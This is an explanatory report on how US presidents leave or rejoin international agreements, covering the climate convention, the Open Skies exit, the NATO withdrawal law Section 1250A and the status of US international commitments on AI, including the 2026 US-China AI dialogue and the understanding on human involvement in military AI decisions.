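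The withdrawal from the climate convention has come up indirectly in another case. The Justice Department is suing to strike down a New York law that makes energy producers pay for their emissions, arguing in part that the law conflicts with American foreign policy. New York replied that a government leaving the convention no longer has a foreign policy on emissions, so the law can't conflict with one. The department answered that the withdrawal strengthens its case, as E&E News' *DOJ: Treaty withdrawal bolsters case against NY climate law* reports. The court might comment on the effect of the withdrawal, but it would not have to decide whether Trump could withdraw alone.

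Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and the new members take their seats in January 2027, which gives them about eight weeks to object before the exit takes effect. A Senate resolution against the exit would be the kind of formal opposition that Justice Powell found missing in *Goldwater*, though Republicans could block it with a filibuster. The House could act by a simple majority, but the Constitution gives it no part in approving treaties. A statute blocking the exit would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

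### How a later president could return

Under international law, rejoining is simple. A country becomes a party to the convention 90 days after depositing its formal acceptance, and to the Paris Agreement 30 days after depositing a separate one. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so if a president acted on 20 January 2029, the US could be back in the convention by 20 April and in the Paris Agreement by 20 May. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, has said the doors "remain open".

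American law is less clear on who must approve a return to the convention. Nevitt and Patel describe three routes that Galbraith has identified. First, a president could ask the Senate for its consent again, which the Center for Biological Diversity calls nearly impossible. Second, a president could rejoin without the Senate's consent, for example by treating the convention as an executive agreement. Third, a president could rely on the consent the Senate gave in 1992.

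Galbraith thinks a president could rejoin the UN climate convention using the Senate's 1992 consent, though nobody has tested this. The Senate set no time limit and did not require continuous membership, and Trump's withdrawal did not repeal its resolution. She also argues that if one president may withdraw from a treaty without the Senate, the next should be able to rejoin without it. Nevitt and Patel consider this the most likely route and the easiest to defend.

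The opposing argument is that the Senate consented to one ratification, which the withdrawal has undone. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, points out that no court has decided whether the old consent survives. Fordham International Law Journal's *Signed with Advice and Consent, Withdrawn Without* notes that presidents have already taken the country back into the International Labour Organization and UNESCO after unilateral exits. These precedents support Galbraith's argument only by analogy, because the United States had joined both organisations under acts of Congress, which stay in force until Congress repeals them. Lawyers dispute whether a Senate resolution lasts in the same way.

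Congress could try to block a return by passing a law to cancel the 1992 resolution. Trump would presumably sign it, but the Democrats who will control Congress for the rest of his term are unlikely to pass it. A later Congress would have to override the veto of a president who wanted to rejoin. Biniaz and Galbraith suggest that the Senate could also repeal its own resolution, which would avoid a veto. Opponents could challenge the return in court, but standing and the political question doctrine would be obstacles, as they are for challenges to withdrawals.

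### What the form of an agreement protected

The form of each agreement determined how much warning its partners got before the United States left, from none for the Iran deal to a year for the climate convention. The three-year wait in the Paris Agreement did more to delay withdrawal than any vote in Congress.

The laws behind each agreement also mattered. Congress had left its sanctions on Iran in place, so the deal would have lapsed if a president had stopped waiving them. Climate policy relied on regulations under the Clean Air Act, and leaving the Paris Agreement could not repeal them. The administration had to dismantle those regulations separately, and in February 2026 it revoked the legal basis for many of them, the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

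Senate consent may have made the convention politically harder to abandon. Trump announced the first Paris exit within five months of taking office in 2017 but stayed in the convention for that whole term. But he also had less reason to leave the convention, because it demanded little of the United States. When he later decided to leave it, the 1992 vote gave opponents a constitutional argument but no means of stopping him, because neither the Senate in 1992 nor any later Congress had set conditions on leaving. The clearest benefit of that vote may come later, if it allows a future president to rejoin without having to find 67 senators.

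## Can Congress forbid a withdrawal, as it did for NATO?

Since 2019 Congress has passed several laws to delay or prevent a president's exit from particular treaties. Trump ignored one of them in 2020, when he left the Treaty on Open Skies. The strictest, Section 1250A of the 2024 defence authorisation act, bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. No president has defied it, and no court has ruled on whether Congress may pass such a law.

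### The Open Skies exit

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory and share the data. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the treaty took effect only in 2002, when satellites already did much of the same work. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), which defended the American exit, quotes a Senate committee that had expected only "marginal direct benefit" for the United States. American officials later complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border while gathering valuable intelligence on its own flights. Supporters in Congress thought the treaty reassured European allies.

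In 2019 a House committee tried to stop the Pentagon from spending money on a withdrawal unless the secretaries of state and defence certified certain conditions. The Justice Department objected that this would intrude on an exclusive power of the president. Congress then passed a milder rule, Section 1234 of the 2020 defence authorisation act. It required the two secretaries to tell four congressional committees, at least 120 days before any notice of withdrawal, that leaving served national security and that the United States had consulted the other parties. Trump signed the act but said he would follow the rule only as far as his "exclusive constitutional authorities" allowed.

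On 22 May 2020 the secretaries told Congress that the United States was leaving. They confirmed both required points, but Trump had ordered them to send the notice at once, without the 120-day wait. The chairmen of two House committees called this a "direct violation" of Section 1234, in a letter summarised by the American Society of International Law. The exit took effect on 22 November, after the six months the treaty requires (Rademaker 2021).

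Those 120 days could have changed who made the final decision. If Trump had waited, he could have given notice on 19 September at the earliest, and the six months would have run until 19 March 2021, two months into Joe Biden's presidency. Biden could then have revoked the notice, though he might not have, since his administration decided that May not to rejoin.

Congress did not respond formally. According to the Congressional Research Service, members introduced a measure declaring that the withdrawal had broken federal law, but it never passed.

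### Why OLC called the power exclusive

OLC had advised the White House before the exit, and it put its reasons in writing on 22 September 2020. It first concluded that Section 1234 imposed a 120-day restriction on the president. The section placed the duty on two cabinet secretaries, but a president must make sure that subordinates obey the law. OLC therefore rejected an easier reading, under which the secretaries only had to make their best efforts if the president told them in time.

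The main argument starts from powers that plainly belong to the president, such as ratifying treaties, carrying them out and speaking for the country abroad. A notice of withdrawal exercises a right under the treaty and delivers a diplomatic message. OLC concluded that the president decides whether and when to send it, and that Congress, which has no similar responsibility, may not interfere. It compared withdrawal with the recognition of foreign governments, which the Supreme Court held to be an exclusive presidential power in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), and said the nation must "speak with one voice" on both subjects.

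OLC then asked whether any power of Congress could justify the rule. Congress may regulate war, foreign commerce and immigration even when this affects diplomacy. It may also pass laws that carry out a treaty or override its effect inside the United States. In OLC's view, Section 1234 did none of this and only controlled when the executive could send a message abroad. OLC also thought it differed from the bargains Congress makes over trade, where Congress promises a quick vote on an agreement if the president accepts conditions, because a president can turn down such an offer and Section 1234 offered nothing in return.

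The same reasoning would condemn Section 1250A. If Congress may not delay an exit by 120 days, it can hardly forbid one.

OLC also relied on history. It found no earlier law that prohibited or delayed an exit, and no treaty that Congress had kept in force against the president's wishes. It admitted that the record is mixed on whether Congress can order a president to leave a treaty. Chester Arthur carried out such an order in 1883, as did Woodrow Wilson in 1915. But Rutherford Hayes vetoed one in 1879, and Wilson refused to obey another in 1920.

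However, Hayes's and Wilson's objections only weakly support an exclusive presidential power. Hayes objected that only the president and two-thirds of the Senate together could change a treaty. Wilson called such changes part of the treaty-making power, which the president shares with the Senate. Both denied that Congress could order such changes by statute, but that does not mean a president may make them alone.

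The Congressional Research Service believes the 2020 opinion was the executive branch's first public claim that the power is exclusive, but OLC had made the claim inside the government decades earlier. In 1979, some senators wanted a vote on any exit from SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union. The treaty had an extraordinary-events clause, and OLC advised that only the president could judge whether such events had occurred. It said the Senate could not reserve a vote on withdrawal, even as a condition of its consent to the treaty. In 1988, OLC objected on similar grounds to a bill on countries that supported terrorism. Congress adopted neither proposal, so the claim remained untested until the Open Skies exit.

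### What Section 1250A says

Taheran notes that the act containing the Open Skies rule also barred the use of funds to leave NATO. Trump's signing statement objected to that too. Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who is now Trump's secretary of state, wanted a direct prohibition. Congress approved their measure in December 2023, and President Biden signed it. The vote came amid long-standing concerns that Trump might leave the alliance if he returned to office, according to *Congress approves bill barring presidents from unilaterally exiting NATO*, from Kaine's office.

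No president may "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" the United States from the North Atlantic Treaty without approval. "Denounce" matches the treaty's exit clause, under which a country leaves by giving a "notice of denunciation". "Suspend" covers a president who stops carrying out the treaty while the country remains a member, as Trump did with the INF Treaty in February 2019.

Section 1250A allows the president to withdraw from NATO only if two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act. Judge Gasch had named almost the same two routes in *Goldwater*, and Koh's mirror principle would also require Congress to take part, but Section 1250A puts the requirement in a statute. An act needs only simple majorities and the signature of a president who presumably wants to leave, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Forty-one senators could therefore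 block both routes as long as the filibuster remains in place. A majority of the House could block an act, but not withdrawal with the Senate's consent.

**The funding bar** prohibits spending appropriated money on an unapproved withdrawal. Leaving NATO would cost little, since the president need only sign a notice and have the State Department inform the other members, but it would still use appropriated money because the officials who do the work draw government salaries. OLC would probably reject this clause as well. In 2011 it found a spending ban unconstitutional insofar as the ban restricted the White House science office's diplomacy with China, and the 2020 opinion cites that advice.

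Under the NATO law, the president must consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses about "any initiative" to leave. The president must also notify them of "any deliberation or decision" as soon as possible, and at least 180 days before acting. Because the treaty itself requires one year's notice, even an approved exit would take about eighteen months unless Congress shortened the wait, whereas a president who ignored the law could complete the withdrawal in twelve months.

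Section 1250A does not specify who may enforce it. The Senate's version included a procedure for authorising a lawsuit, but negotiators from the two houses removed it when they agreed on the final text in conference. A chamber that wanted to sue would therefore have to organise a vote after the president had acted, with the notice period already running.

In March 2025 Representative Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, introduced the NATO Edge Act, which would have provided the missing authority to sue. The summary on Congress.wiki shows no progress since then.

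### Jackson's three categories

A court that agreed to hear a case about Section 1250A would probably start from the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had taken over the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, arguing that the strength of a president's claim to power depends on what Congress has said about the subject. Later courts adopted his account.

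| What Congress has done | The president's legal position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Strongest, because judges presume the action is lawful | Polk's notice to Britain in 1846 |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" | Bush's exit from the ABM Treaty |
| Forbidden it | Weakest, the "lowest ebb", and lawful only if the power is exclusive | An unapproved exit from NATO |

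The Supreme Court said in 1981 that real cases fall along a spectrum rather than into three distinct categories. Section 1250A would still put an unapproved NATO exit very close to the end where presidential power is weakest. Bradley and Eichensehr said in their session at Brookings that a statute forbidding the exit takes away the advantage presidents have had while Congress was silent. Long practice may show that a president can act when Congress says nothing, but to overcome a prohibition, the president has to show that Congress had no right to legislate on the matter, and judges must examine that claim "with caution", in Jackson's words.

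### Would Section 1250A survive in court?

The president's best precedent is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law on passports for Americans born in Jerusalem. It seems to have been the first time the Court upheld a president in Jackson's weakest category, where the president acts against a statute. The Constitution does not mention recognizing foreign states, but the justices inferred that power from the president's role in receiving ambassadors, making treaties and appointing envoys. They held that the power belongs to the president alone, based on earlier cases, past practice and the need for the country to speak with one voice.

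*Trump v. United States* (2024) also helps the president, though less directly. In that case, which concerned the criminal prosecution of a former president, the Court said that no law, criminal or otherwise, may restrict a president's exclusive powers. It counted among them some that the Constitution does not spell out, such as dismissing officials whom the president appointed. A government lawyer would stress that example because it supports the old comparison between ending treaties and dismissing officials. But the Court did not discuss leaving treaties, so the decision leaves open whether the power to leave them is exclusive.

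Defenders of Section 1250A would distinguish treaties from recognition, because the Constitution expressly gives the Senate a part in making treaties but gives Congress no part in recognising foreign states. *Zivotofsky* was also a narrow ruling. The government had claimed exclusive authority for the President over diplomatic relations in general, and the Court declined to go that far. OLC's 2020 opinion relies on much the same broad claim, which is a serious weakness.

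Congress can also point to its own power under the Constitution to make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the federal government's powers, including the power to make treaties. In Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once worked at OLC, argues that a law on how treaties end could fall under this power, which the 2020 opinion does not mention. OLC would answer that helping to carry out a treaty does not include controlling the president's diplomacy.

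Congress has further arguments over NATO that it lacked over Open Skies. The alliance involves a promise to help defend other countries, and the Constitution gives Congress the powers to declare war, to raise and fund the armed forces and to provide for the common defence. OLC noted that Section 1234 raised no conflict between the president and Congress's authority over war, a claim that would be harder to make about an alliance.

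The "one voice" argument is also weaker against Section 1250A than it was in *Zivotofsky*. The passport law required the State Department to issue official documents that contradicted the president's position on Jerusalem. Section 1250A stops the president from sending one particular message but does not make anyone say anything to a foreign government, so the United States would still speak only through the president. OLC replies that preventing a message controls diplomacy as surely as dictating one. That is true, but the same reasoning would also count against many ordinary statutes that restrict what a president can offer other countries.

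OLC also cited the need for speed, quoting the D.C. Circuit's remark in *Goldwater* that ending a treaty often requires "immediate action". This is hard to accept for NATO, because a member stays in the treaty for a year after giving notice. A president with good reasons to leave would have time to present them to Congress.

The president's strongest argument is historical. In *Zivotofsky*, the justices looked for statutes that directly opposed a president's decision on recognition and found none. They did not count occasions when presidents had merely cooperated with Congress. By that standard, Polk's request to Congress in 1846 and similar episodes prove little, and Section 1250A is the first law to prohibit a withdrawal.

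Goldsmith doubts that the Supreme Court would treat the history of treaty termination like the history of recognition. He cites Bradley's finding that nineteenth-century presidents claimed recognition as an exclusive power but made no such claim about ending treaties, where Congress took part more often and with less controversy. Goldsmith adds that the 1798 act ending the French treaties may carry weight with justices who care about the Constitution's original meaning. He suggests that if Congress could order an exit, it could arguably also forbid a president to leave without its consent. OLC would answer with Bradley's point that the act was tied to war.

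No court has ruled on a statute like Section 1250A, so each side must argue from cases about other powers, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that these precedents may not give a clear answer. Congress seems to have the better argument over NATO, mainly because *Zivotofsky* was narrow and the Senate's role in treaties is plain, but that may not help much in practice. Goldsmith thinks it "very far from certain" that the Supreme Court would agree with OLC, yet he expects that Trump could probably leave NATO anyway, because executive branch lawyers would approve the exit and the courts might find that nobody had standing to challenge it. OLC has not withdrawn its opinion, and the executive branch would follow it until a court ruled otherwise.

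### Trump's threat to leave in 2026

On 1 April 2026, during the war with Iran, Trump spoke of his "disgust with NATO" because its members had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf. He said he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) reports speculation that he would announce a withdrawal in a televised speech that evening, but he did not.

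The threat revived interest in Section 1250A. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Sponsored Law Now Blocking Trump From Exiting NATO* (2026) called the law a major obstacle and noted that Trump's secretary of state had sponsored it. Eight days later, a group of senators led by Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, stressed that the Senate has a say in any withdrawal (Bloomberg Government, *NATO Gets Bipartisan Show of Senate Backing Amid Trump Criticism*, 2026).

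Section 1250A requires a president to tell the committees about "any deliberation" on leaving NATO. Trump said he was "absolutely" considering it, which would seem to count as deliberation. The White House could answer that he was thinking aloud and that no formal process had begun. "Deliberation" is vague enough to support either reading, and Congress would have little means of enforcing the one it prefers.

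On 24 September Panetta and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced another bill, the NATO Shield Act. Under the bill, as described in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026), a president would have to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering a withdrawal and submit a report on the legal basis, strategic reasons and expected consequences. Any step towards withdrawal would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill would also bar spending on an unapproved exit and provide for fast congressional votes and court review.

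The bill treats leaving NATO as a decision about war, because an exit would affect deterrence and the country's exposure to hostilities. This looks meant to answer OLC's argument, since OLC accepts that Congress has powers over war. The 30-day limit also suits the treaty's timetable, because the United States could revoke a NATO notice for a year, which would leave about eleven months after the deadline to undo it. However, the other members might treat the notice as valid until the president revoked it, and a president who thought the act unconstitutional would refuse to do so. The promise of court review is useful but limited, because whoever sued would still need standing.

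Neither house appears to have voted on the NATO Shield Act. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The Democrats who then take control could reintroduce it, but they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

Trump had not given notice of withdrawal from NATO by early December 2026. Senior officials told Raufoglu in the autumn that there were "no plans" to abandon NATO allies or focus on leaving. They also cited warnings by Trump and his ambassador to NATO that the United States would "re-evaluate" its relations with members that refuse it bases or airspace in future operations. Section 1250A does not obviously stop a president from re-evaluating those relations.

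### What a ban on exit cannot reach

NATO deters an attack only if possible attackers believe its members will fight. James Lindsay, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the dispute over Section 1250A is therefore irrelevant in important ways, since Trump could cripple the alliance by saying he would not honour its obligations. The day after Trump's remarks in April, President Emmanuel Macron of France said daily doubts about a country's commitment "empty" NATO of its substance. Trump had already said during the 2024 campaign that he would encourage Russia to do "whatever the hell they want" to members that were behind on their payments.

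The treaty leaves much to each member's judgment. Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but it requires each of the others to take only "such action as it deems necessary". A president could respond to an invasion of Estonia with only a statement of concern and claim to have complied. The treaty also doesn't set the number of American troops in Europe. A member can even leave NATO's joint military command without leaving the treaty. President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from the command in 1966, and France did not fully return until 2009, but it remained a party to the treaty throughout.

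A determined lawyer could argue that some of this breaks Section 1250A, because the law also forbids a president to "suspend" the treaty. A formal announcement that the United States would no longer defend any ally might well count as suspension. The argument is much harder to make if the president says only that help will depend on the circumstances, because Article 5 allows roughly that. Courts would also be very reluctant to order a president to use force. Congress can declare war and pay for troops, and it requires the president to appoint an ambassador to NATO, but it cannot command the army or make the ambassador cooperate.

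Congress has tried to protect the American military presence in Europe with separate laws. The 2026 defence authorisation act stops the Pentagon from keeping fewer than 76,000 troops there for more than 45 days until the defence secretary and the head of US European Command certify that the cut serves national security and that the United States has consulted its NATO allies, according to *In Senate-Passed NDAA, Shaheen-Led Provision Requires Trump Administration to Consult with Congress*, from Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office. An administration that wants a cut can make that certification itself. The rule also applies only to money for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). A Senate bill for 2027 would require 120 days' notice to Congress before any troop reduction in a NATO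 country. NOTUS reports that it would also stop the Pentagon from removing the army's stocks of heavy equipment from Europe or giving up the post of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, which an American has always held.

The Pentagon has been reviewing its forces in Europe. Stewart (2026), in *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6*, reported that allies feared the six-month review would punish countries that Trump thought had failed to support the war against Iran. *Trump could escalate pressure on NATO if Republicans lose midterms* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reported that some also expected him to put more pressure on NATO if Republicans lost the midterm elections.

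The Republicans did lose, but by mid-November officials expected to withdraw about 5,000 of the roughly 80,000 troops in Europe, not the 25,000 that allies had feared. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) attributes the smaller cut to Washington's approval of higher defence spending by NATO members, not to any act of Congress. That cut would leave about 75,000 troops, slightly below the number that Congress had tried to protect.

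## What has the United States promised on AI, and what would it take to drop each promise?

Congress had a treaty to protect in NATO's case, but the United States appears to have joined no binding international agreement that deals mainly with AI. It has signed one such treaty but has not ratified it. Its other promises on AI are political commitments, which a president can abandon without giving notice.

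The table lists the main commitments as they stood in early December 2026. A president acting alone could end American participation in any of them, so they differ mostly in what has happened to them since they were made.

| Commitment | Form | Date | Who can end it | Notice owed | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies | Political commitment | May 2019 | The president | None | Not renounced |
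| Declaration on military AI | Political commitment | February 2023, revised that November | The president | None | Not renounced, but apparently dormant |
| Bletchley Declaration | Political commitment | November 2023 | The president | None | Not renounced, but largely ignored |
| Seoul Declaration | Political commitment | May 2024 | The president | None | Not renounced, but largely ignored |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty, signed but not ratified | 5 September 2024 | The president, by letter | None | Signature apparently still in place |
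| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Political commitment | 16 November 2024 | The president | None | Not renounced |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Political commitment | November 2024 | The president or the commerce secretary | None | Renamed in December 2025 |
| New Delhi summit declaration | Political commitment | February 2026 | The president | None | Current |
| US-China AI dialogue | Political commitment | September 2026 | The president | None | No published record of the November session |
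| US-China channel for AI incidents | Political commitment | September 2026 | The president | None | Agreed, but unclear whether it is operating |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Political commitment, no published text | 19 November 2026 | The president | None | Known from one official's account |

### How a president withdraws a signature

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, let other countries help negotiate its convention on AI. The Biden administration signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. Countries that join must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country decides how to deal with the risks from other companies. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to work that protects their national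 security.

Biden never sent the convention to the Senate, and the signature alone did not make the United States a party. A signature still has a small legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. It can do that in a letter, a step lawyers often call "unsigning".

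President Clinton signed the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, on 31 December 2000. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature. He asked the UN to record this in its list of signatories. The letter was a few sentences long, gave no reasons and took effect without a waiting period. The Bush administration had a practical motive for sending it, since it was about to ask other governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the court, and opponents could have argued that this defeated the statute's purpose.

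The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for exports of conventional weapons, had moved further toward ratification before a president abandoned it. The Obama administration signed it in September 2013 and sent it to the Senate in December 2016. Trump announced at a National Rifle Association meeting in April 2019 that he was revoking the signature, and he asked the Senate to return the treaty. That July, his administration sent the UN a letter worded much like Bolton's. The Senate had never voted on the treaty, so there was no Senate consent for Trump to override.

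To renounce the AI convention, a president would write a similar letter to the Council of Europe's Secretary General. Trump does not appear to have done so, and the convention was not among the 66 entries in his withdrawal memorandum of January 2026. He may see little reason to renounce it, because its terms are so general that it is hard to think of an American AI policy that would defeat its purpose. If the United States had ratified the convention, leaving would take a little over three months.

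### What happened to Biden's promises

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order governed federal agencies, and revoking it did not cancel any promise to another country. The Trump administration has not formally renounced any of the commitments in the table, but it has mostly ignored them or changed their purpose.

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to work together on the risks. A smaller group repeated much of this in Seoul the following May. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told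 the meeting that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

The refusal left the earlier declarations in place but showed that the new administration did not feel bound to continue them. A year later, the administration signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which was voluntary and focused on spreading AI's benefits. At that summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the United States rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes an intergovernmental session on AI governance in which the United States also took part, at working level.

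On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither the United States nor China signed. The two had agreed on their own channel for AI incidents six weeks earlier, so the United States probably did not object to sharing alerts. The administration seems to prefer dealing with one government at a time.

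The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, are the clearest case of a promise that survived under another name. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The technical work on testing could continue, and the United States never had to announce a withdrawal.

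The US State Department launched the declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than 50 countries eventually endorsed its guidelines on testing military AI, training its users and being able to switch it off. The Trump administration has not disowned the guidelines, but it has done little in public to promote them. In February 2026 it declined to sign a separate declaration at an international summit on military AI in Spain.

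The promise on nuclear weapons is more likely to last. The February 2023 draft of the military declaration called for human control over decisions to use them, but the final version left this out. Biden and Xi Jinping then agreed to it in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments have put the agreement on record, and 陈 (2026), in *中美AI “拐点”？*, a Chinese state television report, lists it among the two countries' steps on AI and adds that the leaders agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The promise also matched existing American policy. The Pentagon had committed to human control in 2022, and Congress endorsed the same policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025. A president who wanted to break the Lima promise would have to reverse a policy that military leaders and Congress support for their own reasons. Their support is probably a better safeguard than the Lima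 statement itself.

Trump's own promises have been just as easy to suspend. In September 2025 he and the British government signed a non-binding technology deal that included joint work on AI. By December his administration had paused it over unrelated trade complaints, including Britain's tax on digital services.

### The September agreement with China

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the meeting a "candid and constructive discussion". *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the results modest. The talks lapsed when Biden left office.

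US-China talks on AI resumed in a new form after Trump visited China in May 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing announced the leaders' agreement to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI before the White House formally did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead for the United States. Expectations were low. A consultant quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. At talks before Xi's state visit in September, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

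The visit ended on 25 September, and each government then published its own account of the results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers AI in one of its eight items. The two countries would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November 2026, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

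The US version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The AI passages quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) closely match the Chinese text, except that they use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When reporters asked about the difference, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that the wording of commitments can differ when two governments issue separate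 summaries instead of signing one document.

The two governments have little reason to flatter each other but described the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words, so the existence of both is well documented, but their content is not. Neither government has defined an "incident", and Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that what each side would have to tell the other is also unclear. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as late as 17 November did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

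Commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963, with an annex specifying the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the line opened that August. No comparable text on the AI channel is public. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television in early October that he understood the channel was already running. A month later, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

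Most of what is known about the dialogue's agenda comes from Bessent. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Kratsios also said that month that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China has not published an agenda. By early December neither government appeared to have published the results of a November session, so it is unclear whether the dialogue met separately from the two presidents.

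These steps may matter despite their thin texts, because officials who talk regularly may keep doing so under a new president. A Chinese think-tank official, quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders personally. But the Geneva talks also began as working-level contacts, and they did not continue after a change of administration.

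### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a principle for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in slightly different ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

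These versions would permit different things. Suppose an officer launches a swarm of drones, which then choose their own targets. This would satisfy Bessent's later version, because a human was involved in launching the operation, but it would break the rule that humans take part in any military decision, because the drones decide whom to attack. It is also unclear what makes an operation "major", or whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

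There does not seem to be a published text that might settle these questions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but this was a call for cooperation on AI in general, not a report of an agreement about the armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin on the day of their meeting, but EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) found only general language on nuclear risks.

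The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, since most military decisions do not involve nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Anyone who accused a later president of breaking it would have to quote a television interview with Treasury Secretary Bessent, and the president could reply that Bessent had misdescribed a conversation.

The US and Chinese armed forces may produce something more formal. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they agreed in September to sign a memorandum soon on preventing crises and staying in contact during them. It might not mention AI, but it could matter if an automated system caused an incident at sea or in the air.

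### What the executive must report to Congress

Since 1972, the Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to send Congress the binding international agreements that the president makes without the Senate. It did not cover non-binding political commitments, so administrations could avoid reporting an important promise by making it non-binding.

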